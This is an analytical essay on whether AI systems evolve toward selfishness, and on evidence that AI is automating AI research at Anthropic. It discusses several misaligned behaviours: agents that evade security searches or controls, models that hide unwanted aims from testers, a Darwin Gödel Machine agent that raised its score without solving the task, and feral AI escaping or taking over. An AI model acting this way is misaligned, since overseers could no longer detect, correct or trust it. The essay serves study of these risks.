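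On this view, among agents that differ slightly in how hard they are to remove, the harder ones to remove will become more common, even if none of them plans to escape or has any notion of being removed. Many other arguments about AI risk assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself because it can't achieve any goal if someone switches it off. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), points out that this depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation, whereas selection is known to produce selfish creatures.

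The account does require inherited variation, many generations, and copying that nobody steers. The last condition is the hardest to judge. In Hendrycks's version, people may approve every purchase and pay for every chip, each picking the best product available, without anyone choosing what the whole population of AIs becomes. Human direction disappears gradually, without any AI taking computers that belong to someone else. In an ecosystem scenario, by contrast, AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources without permission, so they must first gain some independence from their human owners.

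Real cases will often fall between a farm and a jungle. A company might approve each new agent but let the agents adjust their own prompts afterwards. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) objects that the distinction is of little use to regulators until someone specifies how to measure a system's evolvability.

### Why imperfect control may make things worse

Controls can act as selection pressure. A farmer who sprays a field kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. *Evolvable AI* applies this to controls on AI reproduction, arguing that unless they are perfect, the systems that remain will be those best at evading them.

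A made-up example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a million rogue agents are running on the internet, only one of them hides well, and security teams search for them every week. Each search removes 99 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of those that hide well, and each survivor then makes two more copies of itself. After four weeks, about one ordinary agent is left. If the well-hidden agent's line has survived, it now makes up most of the population, and it will keep growing under searches that would have wiped out the original agents.

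But there is a 62 per cent chance that the hiding line dies out as well, because it begins with a single agent and the first search has an even chance of catching it. So imperfect control selects for escape but can still succeed. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody, although it remains the only human disease to have been eradicated. The outcome depends on how often new variants appear. If there are ten well-hidden agents at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is below 1 per cent. An AI that can design its own disguises, instead of waiting for random errors, would make this problem much worse.

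This is why Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be, in the institute's words, "absolute and complete". They propose that a person should approve any step an AI takes to deploy or host itself. They also want developers to record where each modified model came from, as breeders do with pedigrees, and to test routinely for deception so that it no longer gives a model an advantage. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, asks whether a sandbox would be enough, since a system that had evolved to deceive might behave well until its developers released it.

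Central control would be easiest for models that run only in their developers' data centres, where one company can see and stop every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and change the model, and no single person or company can prevent it.

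## The view that AI is bred by people and that self-improvement is not blind

Boudry and Friederich, the philosophers who compare AI to domesticated animals, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this will make AI selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include a farmer breeding sheep, then draws conclusions that hold only for animals nobody breeds. They also argue that an AI that redesigned itself during a takeoff would choose its changes with foresight, so it could leave human control without coming under blind selection.

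### Degrees of Darwinism

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways. Boudry and Friederich compare populations using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a property that populations have to different degrees, such as how closely copies resemble their originals, or how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Populations with plenty of variation and faithful copying are the clearest cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow or shrink without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which multiply without varying.

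AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection. Digital copying is so accurate that new variants may come mostly from designers rather than copying errors. New systems can differ greatly from old ones, and good ideas pass between unrelated systems, so their lines of descent mix. Müller and colleagues expect this borrowing to speed up evolution, while Boudry and Friederich think it weakens natural selection. Both could be right, because borrowing spreads a useful trait quickly but also means that the trait's success no longer depends on the line that produced it.

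Direction is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Designers can direct which variants appear and which survive, but control over survival matters more. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to grow again.

Control of reproduction is also their test for domestication. Animals are domesticated if people decide which ones breed, and feral if they escape and breed by themselves. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Human control has made many dog breeds meek, because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

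Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift". In outline, the argument they attack is:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so AI evolves by natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. So AI will tend to become selfish.

The first step is true if natural selection includes breeding, but the second is true only if it doesn't. Hendrycks had noted in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the difference between natural selection and breeding. Boudry and Friederich agree, but reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve. Defining a selfish trait as one that helps its own information spread doesn't help either. By that definition, a cocker spaniel's floppy ears are selfish, because people find them cute and breed more spaniels.

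This is a good objection to any argument that infers selfishness directly from evolution. It is weaker against Hendrycks's more specific points about markets, such as the advantage of an agent that is expensive to remove, because those don't depend on what happens to wild animals.

Biologists also disagree about whether human control is what makes a species domestic. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species came from a wider range of relationships with people, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Boudry and Friederich could drop the word "domestication" and keep their argument, which needs only that people control the copying. But that control comes in degrees. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping their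 best animals. Companies that each buy the most profitable agent select agents in much the same way.

### Whether markets breed for safety

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and an airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

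They acknowledge two differences between these industries and AI. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI could fail in far more ways than anyone can list. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. They think neither difference would make selection favour selfishness, because an AI with many uses will face many tests and rules, and breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They concede that breeding without this knowledge sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

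The comparison with aviation works only if people notice failures. A plane crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and passengers know which airline to avoid. A poisonous potato makes people ill, so growers soon stop planting it. An AI agent that misreports its results may never cause such an obvious failure, in which case buyers can't select against the fault because they don't know about it.

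Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, and the systems would still count as domesticated as long as people controlled their copying. Similarly, some dogs bred for aggression are dangerous even to their owners. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral and competed for survival over many generations, because it would probably come to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. They can't rule out an accidental release, or someone setting up such a contest on purpose.

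### When the AI is the breeder

Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that escaped human control would not necessarily come under blind selection, as farm animals do when they run wild. Unlike an escaped pig, an intelligent AI that understood its own situation might be able to plan what its descendants will be like. In recursive self-improvement, such a system would decide which features to develop, keep and remove. They see no reason to think this selection would be any more "blind" than selection by people. Even in a nightmare scenario where an AI became superintelligent too fast for anyone to react, blind selection for selfishness would not be the main worry.

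They support this with a long-term trend. For billions of years, natural selection was the only process that could produce complex adaptations. People have since taken over the breeding of crops and livestock, and have begun to redesign languages and legal systems that once developed without much planning. If human intelligence has already reduced the role of natural selection this much, they suggest, greater intelligence should reduce it further. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its successors itself. They call this extrapolation tentative and say that self-modification remains poorly understood.

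Their argument separates two events that people often treat as one, the end of human control and the start of blind selection:

| Who chooses which systems to copy | Which traits spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Those that people want, as far as they can judge | A company picks its next model |
| An AI with foresight | Those that the AI wants, as far as it can judge | A system designs its own successor |
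| Nobody | Those that help a system persist and multiply | Agents copy themselves across hacked computers |

A breakout could go from the first row to the second without passing through the third. It could also stay in the first row, for example if AI does all the research in a laboratory but managers still choose among its products.

The separation seems right, but it concerns only who selects, not whether the selector's aims suit people. Humans are the most foresighted selectors so far, and this has been a disaster for many wild species. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. People crowded out the other mammals because they wanted land and meat, not through a blind process. An AI that redesigned itself with perfect foresight would preserve whatever aims it had, including any that its makers had given it by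 mistake. Boudry and Friederich don't claim otherwise, and they say that scenarios in which self-improving AI outcompetes people "must be taken seriously". Their argument therefore removes only one of the reasons to fear a takeoff.

Foresight is also a matter of degree. An AI far beyond human ability might understand its own design well enough to plan each change. At the start of a takeoff, though, a system is about as good at AI research as people are, and people still make much of their progress by trying things and keeping what scores well. A system that did the same would be a breeder with imperfect tests. The claim that self-improvement isn't blind is therefore least convincing early in a takeoff, when trial and error could still change the aims that later versions go on to protect.

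### Is the argument from deception circular?

One objection is that an AI might work out how people choose between systems and hide the traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood this much would try to subvert its own domestication, but they suspect the objection is circular. Hendrycks set out to explain how AI would become selfish, and an AI that lies to protect its selfish aims is already selfish. For natural selection to be the explanation, AI systems would have to gradually become more selfish and dominant over many generations, without their designers ever selecting effectively against these traits. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

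The objection works against a theory in which selection has to create selfishness from nothing. It fails if unwanted aims can arise some other way, as they can in training, where what earns a high score may differ from what the developers intended.

Suppose a company trains a hundred candidate models, and training gives ten of them an aim nobody intended. Eight show it openly and two hide it. If testing removes the eight and misses the two, the share of models with the unwanted aim falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, so breeding has helped. But both remaining models with that aim hide it, and the company may build its next generation from one of them. This argument isn't circular, because the aim came from training, and selection only removed the models that showed it.

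Boudry and Friederich say that their argument doesn't rule out other catastrophes involving deceptive AI, but that these wouldn't be Darwinian unless selfishness built up gradually. That is a fair limit for an argument about natural selection, but it means that human control over copying gives little protection against this kind of deception, whether or not the process that produced it is called Darwinian.

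### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the later debate concerns one system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the results. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

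The process starts with one coding agent. The agent consists of a language model that never changes, a program that tells the model how to work, and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
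3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The model was frozen, so the gain came entirely from the program around it. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, for instance, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model into the best agent from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the same model in the original agent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four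 hours.

Müller and colleagues described methods like this one as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people set the benchmarks, and benchmark scores largely decide which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. Boudry's description seems better. The AI directs the variation, since each parent decides what to change, but people direct the selection, which matters more in Boudry and Friederich's account.

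How long this will remain true is less clear. A successor from 2026, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built largely at Meta, lets the AI rewrite more of the process:

| Part of the process | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fixed by people | Fixed by people |
| The agent's own code | AI can change it | AI can change it |
| Method for proposing improvements | Partly fixed by people | AI can change it |
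| Choice of parents | Fixed by people | Fixed by people, except in a preliminary test |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed by people | Fixed by people |

The new system did about as well at coding as the old one and could also improve at other work. When it had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, its accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewing agent that people had designed. The zero is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The system also got better at making improvements. In fifty attempts to build a better grader of mathematical proofs, the original version typically made no progress, while versions that had evolved on other tasks made large gains. Zhang and colleagues say that these results don't yet show self-accelerating improvement.

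They also say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change how it chooses and evaluates parents. The earlier paper suggests letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. A system with all these abilities would set its own breeding goals, even if it ran on a company's computers in a locked laboratory. People could still switch it off, but they would no longer direct its development.

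Human-made benchmarks don't guarantee the result people want either. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from making up test results without running any tests. The system found ways to solve the problem, but it also produced an agent that raised its score without solving it. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their experiments, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the self-improvement loop could make an agent's faults worse from one generation to the next.

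### The exchange of 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues had already criticised the domestication argument. Boudry answered in the *Brooms* essay, a version of which Quillette published in May, and then in "Domesticated, not feral", a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July, and Boudry responded in another essay.

Boudry disagrees most sharply with Müller and colleagues about whether making AI more intelligent makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, say that breeding AI for cognitive ability means "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that people have bred chess programs for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In Boudry's view, a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming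 or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs do show that ability can grow without ambition, but they can only play chess. A general-purpose AI also gets better at understanding its tests, finding weaknesses in software and persuading people. If it did acquire an unwanted aim, these abilities would make the aim harder to detect and correct.

Müller and colleagues also think breeding is the wrong comparison for models with public weights, which have no central breeder. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding has usually been decentralised. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and the breeds diverged because the farmers wanted different things. Similarly, having many AI breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish.

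That is probably true of AI as a whole, but one dangerous line might be enough to cause great harm, and having more breeders raises the chance of producing one. Different breeders may also unintentionally favour some of the same traits, such as being easy to copy or hard to remove.

Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may not. Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and that criminals will favour skill at attacking. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but attributes the harm to human motives such as profit, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. The distinction matters for policy, because laws can punish people who breed harmful AI but not evolution. It is less reassuring about the AI itself, since software bred to evade filters will still be good at evading them after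 it escapes.

On deception, Boudry argues that language models merely continue stories. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a person might deceive, just as they declare undying love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or from training. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that this only looks like deception. He argues that a moth's false markings help its genes to spread, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, since a model that deceives people without being caught would avoid that retraining.

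Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle and want regulators to act before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by doing without a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Feral AI and fast takeoff

Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice, and that people would struggle to eradicate it. But he thinks it would threaten human survival only if there were also a fast takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described, in which a rogue system with a slight edge improves so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible. Makers of computer viruses and their opponents have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe,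 and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

The record of computer viruses is reassuring about the threats defenders have faced so far, but most viruses don't vary, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Some disguise their own code, but new methods of attack have mostly come from human programmers, so the record doesn't show that defenders could keep up with software that invents its own. Boudry expects well-behaved AI to hunt down feral AI, which could work provided the defending systems are reliable and at least as capable as their targets.

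Parasites are a weaker comparison. A parasite that kills its last host dies out too, and feral AI would face a similar limit as long as it needed people to run power stations and make chips. If it no longer needed people, it would be more like a competitor than a parasite. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, though he adds that those animals were no match for people, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. The hunters needed only a lasting advantage that their prey couldn't match, not a sudden leap in intelligence. A fast takeoff would give feral AI such an advantage quickly, but a slower rise could also give it one if the defenders fell behind.

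## How much of AI research already runs without people

The fast takeoff that Boudry finds implausible would probably require labour independence, meaning AI research that no longer needs people. Outsiders can't directly observe how close the leading companies are to that, but they can partly observe how fast people and AI do research together, and they learned much more about this in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

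The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

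METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

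Some of the acceleration is visible only from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models are included. But when METR added models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

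The index may also be limited as evidence, because its tasks have checkable answers and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. METR was uncertain how far the result applied to less well-defined work, which includes much research.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

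METR disclosed other weaknesses too. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The public has to take much of the estimate on trust, though these weaknesses give little reason to think it is wrong.

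### The warning threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had written in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

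The private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic conceded the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The errors in these estimates were too large for anyone to tell whether the true figure was above or below 2.

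METR (2026) had been harsher about Anthropic's February report, finding that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it a poor guide to risk. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule as two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has met both conditions. Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" them. A company could meet both while people still came up with every important idea, because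 the rule concerns the speed of research, not whether it needs people.

### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

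One such cause might be a change in training methods. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so Anthropic may simply have had the same acceleration a year later.

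This fits the public scores about as well as METR's explanation does. The pace over the next year might show which explanation is better. A new training method would probably raise the pace once, whereas if AI does more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. METR may already have evidence that favours one explanation, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

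Karthik Tadepalli makes a different objection, which accepts that AI sped up the researchers. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument starts from an equation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them more chips to test them on. If the company doubles C as well, the extra labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra chips multiply it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the pace doubles.

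Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their exponents, which gives 55 per cent to labour and 45 per cent to chips. Splitting METR's 80 per cent this way attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 per cent to research compute, while the remaining 20 per cent comes from something else. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run far more experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster.

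However, Tadepalli had no record of what Anthropic bought and inferred the extra chips from the company's incentives. The calculation also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by AI, Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since research chips have to be bought or taken from training and customers. But by Tadepalli's figures, the cost would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling for AI's share to return to 80 per cent.

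The figures of 80 and 44 per cent conflict less than they seem to. If AI had never sped up the researchers, Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the extra chips, so AI is indirectly responsible for what those chips contributed. If someone had instead capped the research chips, AI would have produced a much smaller acceleration. The first comparison matters for judging how important AI has become, and the second for policy. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

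### How much faster the researchers work

Overall progress depends on many things besides researchers, so if its pace doubles, AI may have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in a few steps.

AI capability grows through better software and larger training runs. If only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than capability growth as a whole. Suppose software used to supply 60 per cent of the growth and larger runs the other 40. For total growth to double, software progress would have to become about 2.7 times as fast, because 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is roughly 2. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

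Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, each with an exponent of a half. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to make up the whole difference, so the required gain in labour is the square of 2 to 3, or a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes more labour than reaching it did. This raises the estimate to around 10.

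A tenfold gain here means that a researcher gets through ten days' work in one. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, since teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for such claims. A company with a fourfold gain should be indifferent between having its AI and having staff without AI who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had produced even a fourfold gain when staff first reported one.

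Cotra's calculation squares the increase in software progress because of what it assumes about chips. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew in step with labour, the squaring is unnecessary, because with equal weights, multiplying both inputs by 2 to 3 multiplies software progress by 2 to 3. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the same increase in progress could therefore mean that researchers are two to three times as fast or four to nine times as fast, depending on how many extra chips they got. Anthropic knows how many, but the figure isn't public.

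In Cotra's account, faster researchers then build better AI, which makes them faster still. What Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. This holds only if the gains keep exceeding the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is the uncertainty in r, and if training rounds stay short enough not to delay progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

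### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with the conclusion, argues that the figure still tells us a surprising amount. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work have equal weight in what they achieve, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. One would expect this to depend heavily on how well code can replace other work, but it hardly does:

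| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, people move on to that work as soon as coding gets quicker. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which frees a lot of their time. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel out. This is partly luck, because they cancel most closely when code output rises about 7.4 times, which is near eight.

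The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and people may ask for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code is also nearly twice as long as it needs to be, the estimate is around 2. Kwa's final estimate for the help from coding agents is about 2.5. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take a gain of about 3.5-fold.

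Kwa's figure is closer to the lower reading of METR's result than to Cotra's tenfold gain, but it describes an earlier period and leaves out help with thinking, reading or planning. By October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat included estimates as high as 12. METR gave these little weight because staff had answered without much thought. Such answers call for caution because developers in METR's early 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

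METR tried to repeat that experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). These developers were probably the ones who benefited most from AI, so the experiment would have underestimated the benefit. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

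In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud got around the problem by giving everyone AI. They randomly assigned people to an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, but random assignment makes it better evidence than any survey about what one generation of models adds to the next.

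Some company figures are about what AI can do by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These figures come closer to measuring independence, but they cover tasks that someone had already separated from the rest of the work. The share of merged code that Claude writes, which had reached 80 per cent by May, is also a limited measure of independence, because an engineer at Anthropic still directs and reviews that code.

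Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a model rates "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Only the next level, "Critical", refers to fully automated research. The company also set a goal of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026. Assistants and interns work on problems that someone else has chosen, so neither the "High" rating nor the "intern" goal implies that research could continue without staff.

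### Research judgement

In April, Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgement, the human input that sceptics most expect to remain scarce. Barlark quotes Anthropic researchers who can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and one who is now held up only by ideas and compute, not code. If people still have to supply the good ideas, automating their coding speeds up their work but doesn't replace them.

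Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems could sometimes predict better than experts which of two research ideas would score higher. Making such predictions is part of research judgement, but a researcher also has to come up with ideas and decide which questions are worth asking.

An AI may not need much judgement when it can test its ideas with little time or compute. For instance, an agent trying to make training code run faster can try many changes, time each version and keep the fastest. That works less well for decisions about a leading model, where one attempt can take months and use a large share of the company's chips. Someone also has to choose the problem and work out how to measure success, which is often the hard part of research.

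AI might already be able to run some kinds of research alone, while still needing people for others. How much the need for people would slow a software explosion depends on how many of the important questions can be tested reliably with little compute. Experiments on small models would be enough for many efficiency improvements, but probably not for deciding what to try in the next full training run.

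### Forecasts of full automation

Several forecasters expected full automation sooner after seeing the evidence from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Cotra likewise thinks a naive reading of METR's findings points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

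Both extrapolations start from METR's estimate for one company, so they share most of its uncertainties, including how much of the acceleration came from AI. They should not count as separate evidence for that estimate.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached similar dates by extending Anthropic's internal data on automation. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His method usefully tracks who does the work rather than how fast it goes. But a project that Claude leads could still depend on a person who makes one good decision a week, and automation may slow as the remaining tasks get harder. The method is crude, but forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI in recent years, which is a reason to take these dates seriously.

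### Taking the people away

A speed-up can't show by itself that research would continue without people. Suppose that at two companies, AI does nine tenths of the research almost instantly and people do the rest, so both companies work ten times as fast as they used to. At the first, people do the last tenth because AI can't. At the second, AI could do it just as quickly as people, but the managers prefer to have people do it. Benchmarks, surveys and counts of code would give the same results at both companies. But if all the researchers went home, research would stop at the first company and continue at the same speed at the second.

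Labour independence means that progress takes none of researchers' time, and no measurement of how productive they are can establish that. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, each piece of progress still takes 40 per cent as much of their time as before, and if they work ten times as fast, it still takes 10 per cent.

A better measurement would come from withdrawing people from some of the work. A company could take a set of similar research projects and randomly leave half of them to AI alone. Managers would still choose the goals and the budget, since those are part of human direction rather than labour, and both groups would get the same models and chips. The company would then divide the progress AI makes alone by the progress people and AI make together. Labour independence would require a ratio close to 1. Even at a ratio of 0.4, though, a company already working at twice its old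 pace could lose all its researchers and still advance at 80 per cent of that old pace.

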